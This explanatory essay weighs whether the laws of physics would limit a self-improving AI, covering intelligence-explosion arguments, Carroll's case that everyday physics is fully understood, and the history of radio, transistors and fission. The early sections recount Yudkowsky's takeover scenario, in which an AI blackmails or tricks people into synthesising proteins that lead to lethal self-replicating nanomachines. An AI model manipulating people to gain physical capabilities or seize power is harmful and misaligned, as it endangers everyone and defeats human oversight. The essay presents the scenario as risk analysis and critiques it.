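# Do the limits of physics cap what a self-improving AI could build, and is science nearing an end of physics?

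## What is the argument that physics would limit a self-improving AI?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People who expect one usually expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round. If the rounds come quickly enough for capability to rise very steeply, this is called an intelligence explosion. Some sceptics argue that physics would limit what such an AI could build. It would have to work with the same atoms and under the same laws as human engineers, and if engineers already get most of what those laws allow, greater intelligence could add little.

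### Self-improvement and bootstrapping

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues add, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, that the improved machines would spot further opportunities for improvement and quickly leave human intelligence far behind.

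Good's premises don't specify how much better each machine is than the last, or how many rounds can follow before something stops them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers to warn of catastrophe from AI, gives numbers for the first of these in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He contrasts an AI in which one self-improvement triggers 0.9994 further ones with an AI in which it triggers 1.0006. In the first case, a single improvement leads to 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,700, improvements in all before the process stops. In the second, the improvements multiply until they reach some limit, and the sceptics' argument is about where that limit lies.

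An AI that improves itself in this way is still software, so it needs a way to build physical things. The proposed solution is bootstrapping, in which the AI starts with today's equipment and uses each gain in intelligence or tools to obtain the next. In Yudkowsky's 2008 version, the AI first solves protein folding well enough to write DNA sequences whose proteins do a chosen job. It emails the sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order, some of which already advertised a 72-hour turnaround at the time. It then pays, blackmails or tricks someone into mixing the vials that arrive. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that accepts instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. That machine builds a better one, and the process repeats until it reaches molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule.

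Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take about a week, though he hedged that the scenario was "strictly something I am thinking of". The guess depends on his assumption that the AI's mind would run a million times faster than a human one, so that it could do more than 19,000 years of thinking in a week. He answered the objection that a fast mind must still wait for slow human hands by saying that it would spend those years looking for the shortest path to fast hands. Elementary molecular interactions take femtoseconds or picoseconds, and he cited an analysis by Eric Drexler, the engineer who worked out much of the theory of molecular manufacturing. The manipulators Drexler analyzed would complete more than a million mechanical operations per second.

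Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, retold the story with the mixed proteins forming a first-stage nanofactory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria". These replicate using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air, spread around the planet and kill everyone at once. The edition on the website of his institute, MIRI, presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. It adds that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and doubt it less since AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. That is a fair reply about the first step, but predicting a protein's shape is some distance from designing a set of proteins that assemble themselves into a factory. The later steps remain in dispute. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, went through them with help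 from Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who knows the experimental side of the field.

A slower version involves no nanotechnology. *The industrial explosion* describes robots building more robots under the direction of abundant AI labour, and tentatively estimates a doubling time of about a year with current physical technology. By comparison, the world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently.

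None of these stories requires a new law of nature, because the proteins in them obey ordinary chemistry and the robots obey ordinary mechanics. If the stories are wrong, it is because the engineering is harder or takes longer than the people telling them suppose, so that is what sceptics have to show.

### The sceptical argument, premise by premise

The parts of the sceptical case lie scattered over blog posts, forum threads and books. In order, they run:

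1. Physicists already know nearly all the laws that matter for technology.
2. Large technological leaps come from the discovery of new laws.
3. Existing technologies already work close to the limits that the known laws set.
4. Science is slowing down, because little is left to discover.

Therefore the leaps of a self-improving AI would be small, or slow to come.

Premise 1 has serious defenders who were not arguing about AI. The physicist Sean Carroll argues for a version of it in *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood*. His title restricts the claim to everyday life, but a superintelligence could work under other conditions, so the question is how complete the known laws are under any conditions that an engineer could create and use.

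The argument depends heavily on premise 2. If large leaps can come from clever use of known laws, an AI would still have plenty to invent after physics was finished. Science Friday's *The laws of physics are just one window on reality* compares this to chess, where knowing how the pieces move does not make someone a good player. But history gives the premise some support. Yudkowsky, who rejects the argument's conclusion, provides an example in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), a response to a deep-learning researcher who had called such an explosion impossible. He imagines showing somebody in 1517 the design of a compressor air conditioner. That person could not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. So some leaps did wait for a law. How far premise 2 can be trusted depends on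 whether the largest leaps did too, and on whether "law" means a fundamental equation or any useful regularity.

Premise 3 is a claim about engineering that needs to be checked one technology at a time. The philosopher Magnus Vinding makes it part of his case in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021). Computing should be examined separately from energy, materials and manufacturing, because an AI runs on computers and the answer for computers may be quite different from the answer for motors.

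Premise 4 contains two claims. The first is that science is slowing, which can be measured. The second is an explanation for the slowdown, close to the science journalist John Horgan's thesis that the great discoveries are behind us. The first could be true without the second. Perhaps each new idea merely takes more work than the last, in which case a few million tireless AI researchers could do that work, though they could not find new laws of physics if none remain to be discovered.

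The word "slow" in the conclusion also depends on a point missing from the four premises, which is that even with complete laws and plenty of room for improvement, somebody has to run the experiments and build the factories. In The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to the takeover story partly on the grounds that intelligence is only one factor in progress. Kording and Marinescu (2025) make the point in economic terms in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, where they argue that AI scales at the speed of computer science while physical capital and labour do not. The strength of this objection depends on how much an AI could design from known laws without waiting for slow experiments, and on how waiting would affect the pace of self-improvement.

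### Ceiling, headroom and speed

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three things: what a technology achieves today, the most that physical law allows (the ceiling), and the ratio of the ceiling to today's performance (the headroom). Suppose an engine turns 60% of the energy in its fuel into useful work. Energy conservation sets the ceiling at 100%, so the headroom is 100/60, or about 1.67. No designer, however intelligent, could improve this engine's efficiency by more than that factor.

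For a heat engine, the second law of thermodynamics lowers the maximum efficiency further. An engine that takes in heat at 1,500 kelvin and gives off waste heat at 300 kelvin can convert at most 1 − 300/1,500, or 80%, of that heat into work, so the possible improvement shrinks to a factor of 1.33.

These ratios don't determine how long the step from 60% to 75% takes. Human engineers might need twenty years. A superintelligence might finish the design within hours, then wait months for castings, durability tests and a production line. A small headroom limits the total gain, but that gain could still arrive suddenly, while a large headroom may take centuries to use up.

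A technology can also be near its limit in one quantity and far from it in others. The 60% engine has little room left to improve in efficiency, but it may have a great deal left in price, weight, working life, or the number of engines a factory makes per week. The robot story above depends entirely on the last of these. The sceptics' examples tend to hold most of the system fixed. In *Intelligence saturation*, the neuroscientist Kording observes that an infinitely smart brain would still not catch every baseball, because the arm moves only so fast. That is true of that arm, but in the bootstrapping story the mind sets out to build a different one, so the relevant limit is how fast any arm could move.

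Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) that very high limits would raise both the final level of capability and the maximum pace of progress along the way. They add that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it meets a physical limit.

### How much room there is above the human brain

The same division that gives 1.67 for the engine gives about five million for the brain. By the figures in Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, each synaptic operation dissipates about 15,000 attojoules (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules). The Landauer limit, the thermodynamic minimum for erasing one bit of information, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, or about 0.003 attojoules at room temperature. Signals in the fastest nerve fibres travel at 150 metres per second,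 a two-millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky concluded that physics permits a brain of the same size and temperature as ours to run a million times as fast, without any exotic form of computing.

The figure of five million is probably too high, because it equates one synaptic operation with the erasure of one bit, and a synapse may well do more work than that. If each operation were equivalent to a thousand bit erasures, the headroom would fall to 5,000. That is still far more than the 1.67 for engines, and an argument that moves from engines to minds has to account for the difference.

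Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares return to the point in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their short answer is "Very smart." Their longer answer relies on the speed of 2025 chips rather than on physical limits. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons, by their figure, fire about a hundred times a second. A transistor can therefore switch about ten million times in the time a neuron takes to fire once. If a machine needed a thousand switches in sequence to do the work of one neural spike, it could still think 10,000 times faster than a person and get through a year of human thought in under an hour. It would also need no sleep, could copy itself, and could share experiences between the copies. None of these advantages would require an improvement in the quality of its thinking.

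They call the calculation an illustration of what physics allows, not a forecast of what simulating a neuron would take, and they concede that researchers don't agree on how much circuitry a neuron's decision to fire would require. The larger gap is that the calculation assumes somebody knows which computation to run. It is a strong answer to the claim that human brains are near a physical limit, and I think it is stronger than any argument for that claim. But it doesn't show how fast the 10,000-fold thinker could build anything.

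*AGI ruin* adds a limit on learning, which bears on how many experiments an AI would need. One bit can rule out at most half of the probability a reasoner has spread over the possible hypotheses. Singling out one of a billion equally likely hypotheses takes at least 30 bits, since 2³⁰ is slightly over a billion. Thirty bits is less than four characters of plain text. Human scientists use vastly more data than that to settle a question, and Yudkowsky infers that the upper bounds on learning from evidence are very high. The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if the bits are informative, and getting one informative bit about a new catalyst, for example, may take a month in a laboratory.

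### Why it matters for judging catastrophic risk

Sceptics often present physical limits as reassuring. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that AI will quite soon run into limits of compute, algorithms, data, scientific progress and the predictability of the world, and that this reduces the risk and gives people more time to adapt.

A low physical limit on what an AI could build would be permanent, and people might hope to contain an AI that could never build much beyond what they already have. Slower progress would only give people more time, though that time could matter a great deal. Yudkowsky thinks the deadliest feature of the problem is that humanity must get a dangerous AI right on the first critical try, and he imagines one AI project defeating another because it reached nanotechnology six hours earlier. If the same progress took thirty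 years, governments and laboratories would see much of it coming and could correct mistakes along the way.

To be reassuring, physical limits would also have to be low enough to keep an AI from becoming dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that modest advantages suffice, and cite the Spanish conquistadors, who were ahead in technology and planning but had the same brains as the people they conquered. The example is weakened by the large part that smallpox and local allies played in the conquest. But it does show how little new physics a catastrophe requires, since the conquistadors' steel, horses and ships were all old technology when they landed.

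## How complete is our knowledge of the laws of physics?

The sceptical argument starts from the premise that physicists already know nearly all the laws that matter for technology. Carroll (2021) gives the most careful defence of something close to that premise in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*. He argues that physicists completely know the laws underlying everyday life, which he defines broadly to include biology, chemistry, existing technology and even the nuclear reactions that make the Sun shine. He excludes black holes, the early universe and dark matter.

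The claim that we know the laws underlying everyday physics covers only the laws, not everything that follows from them. Nobody fully understands high-temperature superconductivity, as Carroll notes in *Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood* (2010), even though the particles involved obey known equations.

### Why the theory comes with a range of validity

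In quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics, the world's basic ingredients are fields that fill all of space. A particle is a unit of energy in one of these fields, such as a photon in the electromagnetic field or an electron in the electron field. To predict how two electrons bounce off each other, physicists add up the ways the two could exchange other particles. Some of these contributions involve exchanged particles of unlimited energy, which often makes the sum infinite.

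Nobody knows what happens at unlimited energy, so there is little reason to trust the part of the sum that covers very high energies. In the 1970s the physicist Kenneth Wilson worked out a systematic way to leave it out. The theorist picks a cutoff energy, written Λ, and sums only up to there. Anything above Λ, including undiscovered heavy particles, affects physics at lower energies only by shifting the numbers in the equations, such as masses and the strengths of forces, and by adding a series of extra terms. The result is an effective field theory, which is accurate well below Λ whatever happens above it.

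For the simplest kind of field, φ, Carroll writes the potential energy as

V(φ) = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

Here m is the mass of the field's particle and each c is a plain number. In the units particle physicists use, φ is an energy and every term must be an energy to the fourth power, so the φ⁶ term has to be divided by Λ². In a process with energy E, that makes the φ⁶ term smaller than the φ⁴ term by a factor of about (E/Λ)². Chemical reactions involve at most about 10 electronvolts per particle (an electronvolt, or eV, is the energy an electron gains from one volt), and physicists have tested the known theory up to about 10¹¹ eV. Using these values for E and Λ gives a factor of (10/10¹¹)², or 10⁻²⁰. The series goes on forever, but the later terms are even smaller.

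The estimate assumes that the c's are close to one. Carroll notes that they are in cases where physicists know the full theory and can calculate them. This isn't guaranteed, and similar reasoning failed for the mass of the Higgs boson. But the Higgs mass turned out far smaller than physicists expected, whereas c₆ would have to be about 10²⁰ times larger than expected to noticeably affect chemistry. Experiments also put separate limits on the extra terms.

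Nothing in Newton's law of gravitation shows that it fails when gravity is very strong. For all Newton could tell, it might have failed for weak gravity, fast objects or antimatter, and only experiments could settle which. An effective field theory includes an estimate of the energy at which it stops being reliable. Once physicists have confirmed it up to some energy, they have good reason to trust it at all lower energies, including for arrangements of matter that nobody has built yet, such as those an AI might build.

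Carroll suspects that quantum field theory isn't the deepest description of nature. He relies on an argument by the physicist Steven Weinberg about theories that obey quantum mechanics and special relativity, in which widely separated experiments don't affect each other and particles exist at low energies. Weinberg argued that any such theory will look like a quantum field theory at low energies. He called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously.

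### What the Core Theory contains

The Core Theory, a name Carroll takes from the physicist Frank Wilczek, combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. The Standard Model is a set of equations from the 1970s that describes the 25 known elementary particles and the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces. "Weak" gravity includes the gravity of planets and falling apples, as well as gravitational waves. It excludes black holes, the very early universe and perhaps neutron stars.

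Very little of this machinery shows up in ordinary objects. Nuclear reactions aside, they consist of electrons and about 254 kinds of stable nuclei, which interact through electromagnetism and gravity. The energies involved are also low:

| Process or limit | Energy (eV) |
|---|---|
| Motion of one proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Binding of the electron in a hydrogen atom | 13.6 |
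| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| Carroll's generous upper limit for everyday life | 10⁹ |
| Energy up to which physicists have thoroughly tested the Core Theory | 10¹¹ |

The tested range of energies depends on the energy of each colliding particle. A moving train has a great deal of energy, but it is spread over so many atoms that each one carries almost none. Similarly, protons in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collide at 10¹³ eV, but the constituents of each proton share its energy, so Carroll puts the tested range at 10¹¹ eV.

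Wilczek makes a similar claim in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) that explicitly includes engineering. He writes that physicists have tested the equations under far more extreme conditions than chemists, biologists, engineers or astrophysicists need.

### Why an undiscovered particle or force would hardly matter

Even if the known fields behave exactly as the Core Theory predicts, other fields could exist. Carroll's argument against this begins with crossing symmetry. If an unknown particle X can push on electrons, the electron and X must exchange something, which Carroll calls Y. In a diagram of this event, an electron and an X enter from the left, a Y passes between them, and both leave on the right. Rotating the diagram by ninety degrees gives a different event. An electron and its antiparticle, the positron, annihilate into a Y, which then turns into an X and an anti-X.

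Crossing symmetry is the rule that the same mathematical expression gives both the probability that an unknown particle X interacts with an electron and the probability that a colliding electron and positron produce X. If X noticeably affects electrons, then collisions between electrons and positrons must produce X at a noticeable rate, provided they have enough energy. So physicists can search for unknown influences on ordinary matter by colliding particles they already know.

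X would have to be electrically neutral, or somebody would have noticed it long ago, so it would leave no track in a detector. Physicists can detect it indirectly through the Z boson, a heavy particle that decays almost at once. The more kinds of particle a Z can decay into, the shorter it lives and the wider the spread in its measured energies. The Large Electron-Positron Collider, the LHC's predecessor at CERN, measured this spread. Expressed as a number of neutrino types, the result was 2.9840 ± 0.0082, where the Core Theory has three. One additional particle that interacted as strongly as a neutrino would have raised the number by about one, which is more than a hundred times the margin of error.

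This rules out any such particle with less than half the mass of the Z, or about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV. The limit is strict because neutrinos barely interact with anything. About ten trillion of them cross every square centimetre near the Earth each second, but only roughly one interacts with an atom in a person's body over a lifetime.

Colliders could have missed a much heavier particle. But if such particles were drifting around us, their total mass could not exceed that of the dark matter, whose density astronomers know roughly. For particles of 10¹² eV, that allows at most one in every three litres of space. A litre of water contains more than 10²⁵ molecules, so it's hard to see how one stray particle could make a difference.

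That leaves forces carried by very light particles. These need separate treatment because a force can be obvious even if its carrier has never been detected. Nobody has detected a single graviton, yet the combined pull of the Earth's atoms holds people to the ground. Heavier carriers give forces a shorter range, and a carrier of 0.2 eV would give a range of about a micrometre. Any new force on ordinary matter would have to act on some mixture of electrons, protons and neutrons, so physicists look for it by measuring the forces between objects of different chemical composition. At distances of a millimetre or more, a new force must be at least a thousand times weaker than gravity. At a micrometre it could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but that is still only 10⁻²⁷ of the strength of electromagnetism. At the size of an atom it could be at most a millionth as strong as electromagnetism,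 so ordinary electric forces would swamp it.

### Earlier announcements that physics was nearly over

One concern about claims that physics is nearly complete is that eminent scientists have made similar claims before. The astronomer Simon Newcomb supposedly announced in 1888 that astronomers were nearing the limit of all they could know. According to Today in Science History, that sentence circulates widely but always without a source. *Newcomb looked to astronomy's future* (Carter and Carter, 2010) traces his actual words to a speech he gave in November 1887, published the following January. He thought astronomers were "fast reaching the limits of our knowledge", but added that they still had a great deal to learn. He was referring to the old astronomy of cataloguing stars and planets and computing their motions, and he treated the study of starlight as a new and worthwhile science.

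The physicist Albert Michelson hedged too. In an 1894 address, *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, he warned that it is never safe to say physics has no more marvels in store, then said that physicists had probably firmly established most of the "grand underlying principles". He was blunter in his 1903 book, where he wrote that the more important fundamental laws "have all been discovered". That statement is more embarrassing because physicists had by then already found radioactivity, the electron and the first signs of quantum theory. But even in that book, he expected measurements under extreme conditions to reveal further laws.

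Many of his colleagues agreed. According to Nautilus, a professor told Max Planck that theoretical physics was approaching the perfection of geometry, and Planck later started the quantum revolution.

In his inaugural lecture at Cambridge in April 1980, Stephen Hawking asked whether physicists might have a complete, unified theory by 2000. His answer was "maybe" (Johnston, 2018, *Hawking on the end of theoretical physics*). Towards the end of the century, he conceded in *The Theory of Everything* that they wouldn't quite make it. In his 2002 lecture *Godel and the End of Physics*, he returned to whether a complete theory is possible at all. M-theory, a candidate for the unified theory, had made him wonder whether any finite number of statements could describe the universe.

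Hawking's failed forecast doesn't count against Carroll, who makes no such forecast. In *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (2010), he wrote that he had no idea how close physicists are to a theory of everything. He expects them to find more particles and forces, and perhaps phenomena that quantum field theory cannot describe. He claims only that these discoveries won't change the rules at everyday energies.

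Michelson's claim is the closer parallel because it was also about the principles behind ordinary phenomena. Carroll replies that anybody in Michelson's day could have refuted it by pointing at the Sun or a table, because the physics of the time could not explain why the Sun shines or why tables are solid. Wilczek adds, in *Future Summary*, that classical physics could not even address what matter is. Today nobody can point to an everyday phenomenon that conflicts with the Core Theory.

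A commenter on Carroll's post objected that physicists around 1900 hadn't seen why the Sun shines or why tables are solid as big problems either. That is not quite fair, since Lord Kelvin and the geologists had argued for decades over how long the Sun could have been burning. Still, people can overlook obvious puzzles, and Carroll's case would be weak if it rested only on the absence of puzzles. But his argument from the cutoff doesn't depend on that absence, and Michelson had no comparable argument.

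### Does "everyday life" keep growing?

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow takes the historical objection further in *Physics of Everday Life* (2019). He argues that leading thinkers at many times would have said what Carroll says, yet everyday life kept changing. His own now includes GPS, which works only because engineers understood relativity. He also asks whether people could do more if they knew more physics, and says he would certainly use a teleporter. One commenter on Carroll's *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge* similarly suggested that future everyday life may include devices that connect exotic phenomena to ordinary fields.

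Carroll's limits concern energy and the strength of interactions, so new technology doesn't change them, though Fortnow is right that the meaning of "everyday" can stretch. GPS devices rely on relativity in the weak-gravity form that the Core Theory already contains. Crossing symmetry applies to machines as well as bodies. A machine made of ordinary matter could make use of an unknown particle only if the two interacted, and the stronger the interaction, the more easily colliders would have produced the particle.

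In *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, the philosopher Emily Adlam (2024) also questions the assumption that small things always determine what large things do. Physicists use a procedure called the renormalization group to calculate how masses and the strengths of forces change with the scale of measurement. They usually think of it as running from small distances to large ones and losing detail on the way. Adlam argues that it loses detail about the state of a system but not about its laws. Except at special points, physicists can calculate the equations for small distances from those for large distances just as well as the reverse. So the mathematics doesn't settle which scale is the basic one.

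Adlam presents this as a possibility to take seriously but doesn't claim to have proved it, and she is mostly concerned with distances far smaller than an atom. She grants that explaining large things by small ones has worked very well in chemistry. If she is right, physicists may be looking for new laws in the wrong place, but the measured behaviour of electrons and nuclei would not change, and engineers could keep using the same equations.

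Carroll himself lists some loopholes, including a force that depends on how particles are arranged, so that it appears when they form a human brain but not when they form a cantaloupe. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this carefully, and he sees little reason to. Of all the loopholes, this one would matter most to a superintelligence, which might arrange atoms in ways that have never existed.

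The physicist Don Page also sees a gap when it comes to brains, writing in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020) that there is "virtually no direct evidence" on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. That may be literally true, since nobody has ever calculated a brain's behavior from the equations, but the same is true of other complicated objects, such as a piece of fruit. Carroll argues that an object's complexity is no evidence that its atoms obey different rules.

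### Which open problems could touch technology?

The Core Theory leaves major questions unanswered. It has no particle that could make up dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity astronomers observe. It doesn't explain why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. It also doesn't solve the hierarchy problem, which is to explain the enormous gap between the mass of the Higgs boson and the Planck scale, the energy at which quantum effects in gravity become important. Its quantum theory of gravity is only an approximation that works when gravity is weak.

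Dark matter is nearby, but there isn't much of it. At the density Carroll uses, a volume the size of the Earth contains about half a kilogram. Using it would also require a way to hold it, and so far it has passed through every detector without leaving a confirmed trace.

Among the gaps in known physics, the unexplained excess of matter over antimatter could matter most for technology. Most explanations involve some process that can create or destroy protons and neutrons without their antiparticles. A machine that could run such a process at will might convert ordinary matter almost entirely into energy, whereas fusion releases less than 1% of the mass of its fuel. But the process presumably ran in the extreme heat just after the Big Bang, and physicists have watched huge tanks of water for decades without confirming a single proton decay.

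The hierarchy problem and quantum gravity look less promising. Solving the hierarchy problem might reveal new heavy particles, but they would probably decay at once. Quantum gravity matters mainly inside black holes, in the very early universe, and at energies up to a million billion times higher than the LHC can reach.

Carroll concludes that any particles left to find will be nearly useless to engineers. They will either require a multi-billion-dollar accelerator to make and vanish within zeptoseconds (a zeptosecond is 10⁻²¹ seconds), or interact with ordinary matter too weakly for anyone to manipulate. He doesn't consider a heavy particle that lasts a long time and interacts strongly. Existing colliders could not have made such a particle if it were heavy enough, and his limit on density covers only particles already drifting through space, not manufactured ones. An AI that could produce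 it in bulk would have a new building material. But making one gram of anything from energy takes at least 9 × 10¹³ joules, about a day's output from a large power station, and accelerators waste nearly all the energy they use.

### The search for new particles

Theorists expected the LHC to find some of the missing physics, in the form of new particles only slightly heavier than the Higgs boson. They were following an idea that Edward Witten proposed in 1981 to solve the hierarchy problem. For *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*, published in January 2026, the science journalist Natalie Wolchover returned to physicists she had first interviewed in 2012, the year the collider found the Higgs. The LHC has produced only the 25 particles of the Standard Model, and the more precise its measurements become, the better they match the existing equations.

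This result supports Carroll's argument, though less than it may seem to. His argument depends on the Core Theory holding up to 10¹¹ eV, which it does. Discovering a dozen heavier particles would not have undermined his argument.

The LHC will run for at least another decade. CERN's physicists want to follow it with the Future Circular Collider, whose 91-kilometre tunnel would be more than three times as long as the LHC's. It would first collide electrons, whose cleaner collisions allow more precise measurements. By the end of the century it would switch to protons, at about seven times the LHC's energy. Formal approval and funding won't come before 2028. American physicists favour a collider for muons, which resemble electrons but weigh 200 times as much and have to collide within microseconds, before they decay. It would take about 30 years and cost 10 to 20 billion dollars. China has settled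 for a lower-energy machine that costs hundreds of millions.

None of these projects is guaranteed a discovery, as the LHC was with the Higgs. The particle physicist Adam Falkowski predicted in 2012 that his field would slowly decay, and he told Wolchover that he now thinks its experimental side is dying. He sees "absolutely no hints" of anything within reach of the next collider. He says talented young researchers are leaving for other fields or data science because any reward is so far off.

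Matt Strassler, a particle physicist affiliated with Harvard, thinks his colleagues have focused too much on high energies. Lighter particles could have gone unnoticed in the LHC's data if they interact weakly enough. An unstable kind of dark matter, for example, might show up as a few more pairs of muons than expected. He is also enthusiastic about experiments on the decay of thorium-229, which might reveal that supposedly constant numbers in the laws of physics vary. Such a discovery would be compatible with Carroll's argument, which permits light particles that interact weakly. That weak interaction would probably also make the discovery of little use for building things.

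Jared Kaplan believes that AI will soon make all this planning irrelevant. He left theoretical physics in 2019 and co-founded Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He told Wolchover there is "like a 50% chance" that within two or three years AI will mostly replace theoretical physicists and write papers as good as Witten's with little human help. He said that if anyone builds a collider in ten years, it will be AI. Horgan recalls in *Facing the End of Science* that Hawking raised the idea in 1980, in the same lecture in which he asked about the end of theoretical physics.

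Cari Cesarotti, a postdoctoral theorist at CERN, doubts it. She notices the chatbots' mistakes and thinks physics students rely on them too heavily. She thinks the field needs people who read textbooks and try to come up with new solutions to the hierarchy problem. Her complaint is about the chatbots of early 2026 and their effect on students, so it is weak evidence about what later systems will be able to do. Kaplan was offering a guess, and he has a company to promote.

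Even if Kaplan is right, the new theorists would start with the same data as the old ones. Mikhail Shifman, another particle physicist, asked Wolchover in 2012 how anyone is supposed to guess something about nature without guidance from experiments. Wolchover allows that a superintelligence might find a deeper pattern in the 25 known particles that people have missed. But if several patterns fit the existing data equally well, the AI would have to run an experiment to choose between them. An experiment like Strassler's thorium decay would be more practical because it doesn't need a 91-kilometre tunnel.

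## Do large technological leaps need new laws of physics?

Even if the known laws hold everywhere an engineer could work, as Carroll argues, the sceptic still has to show that large leaps depend on finding new laws. Some past leaps did. Nobody in 1800, however clever, could have designed a radio, because physicists had not yet discovered electromagnetic waves. But many other inventions came decades after the discovery of the last law they needed.

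### Electric power, radio and the transistor

In 1831 Michael Faraday found that moving a magnet through a coil of wire produces a current in the wire. A generator does this on a larger scale, using steam or falling water to supply the motion. Before Faraday, people got steady currents from batteries, and better batteries would not have led to a power station. Faraday's law made power stations possible, but engineers needed another half century to build a practical one. Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street station in New York, one of the first to sell electricity to the public, in 1882.

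Radio followed more directly from theory. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell combined the laws of electricity and magnetism into one set of equations and calculated that electromagnetic waves should travel through empty space at the speed of light. Heinrich Hertz produced such waves in his laboratory about twenty years later, and in 1901 Guglielmo Marconi reported a signal across the Atlantic.

The transistor, the electronic switch used in computer chips, is a less clear case. It is made from a semiconductor such as silicon, whose conductivity changes enormously when a trace of another element is added. Physicists couldn't explain this until they had quantum mechanics, which dates from 1925 and 1926, and Bell Labs built the first transistor in 1947. Yet radio operators had used semiconductor crystals as detectors since the early 1900s without any theory of how they worked. Julius Lilienfeld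 applied for a patent on a device much like a modern transistor in 1925, before Erwin Schrödinger published his equation for quantum mechanics. There is no good evidence that Lilienfeld built a working one, so the theory probably mattered a great deal, but mostly for understanding and purifying the material.

### Nuclear fission

The best evidence for the premise comes from nuclear physics. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and believed they had made new, heavier elements. They had actually split the nucleus, but nobody realised this for almost five years, as Segrè, who took part in the experiments, recalls in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (1989). According to the American Institute of Physics, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in December 1938 that bombarded uranium seemed to turn into much lighter elements. They wrote to the physicist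 Lise Meitner, who worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the nucleus was breaking in two.

A working weapon came about six and a half years after the discovery of fission. The US government's archived *Energy Timeline* dates the first self-sustaining chain reaction to 2 December 1942 and the first test of a bomb to 16 July 1945. The National Park Service says over 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project.

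In *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, Meitner and Frisch (1939) calculated that the two halves of a split uranium nucleus would fly apart, because both are positively charged, with about 200 million electronvolts of energy. The energy of a chemical bond is only a few electronvolts. A kilogram of uranium contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms, so splitting all of them releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules. That is roughly two million times the energy from burning a kilogram of petrol and 20 million times the energy from exploding a kilogram of TNT.

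No search among chemical explosives could have led to nuclear weapons, because chemical bonds don't store that much energy. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a survey by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that explosives had improved from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT per kilogram, counting the weight of the whole bomb. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equals about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

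The million-fold gain in energy per kilogram didn't bring a clear gain in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an additional atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT itself cost about $10,500. The data are thin, and the TNT figure leaves out the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb.

The discovery of fission in 1938 also revealed no new fundamental law. Meitner and Frisch described fission in what they called "an essentially classical way", picturing the nucleus as a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds the drop together, but the nucleus's electric charge pushes it apart. By their rough estimate, the two effects cancel at around atomic number 100. Uranium, at 92, is only barely stable, so the energy from one captured neutron can make it wobble and divide. The energy released, 200 million electronvolts, also matched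 what physicists expected from the masses of the elements, which they had already measured. The fundamental theory of the strong force, which holds nuclei together, came in 1973, 28 years after the first atomic bomb.

A more capable mind might therefore have found fission sooner. The Nuclear Museum quotes Frisch as saying, "It could have been foreseen if only we had been clever enough." The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that uranium might be breaking into large pieces. According to *A Brief History of the Delayed Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (Holden, 1989), other scientists considered this wholly incompatible with the known laws of physics. They knew that an electrical barrier keeps even small charged particles from escaping a heavy nucleus, so a far larger fragment seemed to have no chance of escaping. The laws they relied on were correct, but they mistakenly pictured a fragment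 being knocked out of the nucleus, when the whole nucleus could change shape and split.

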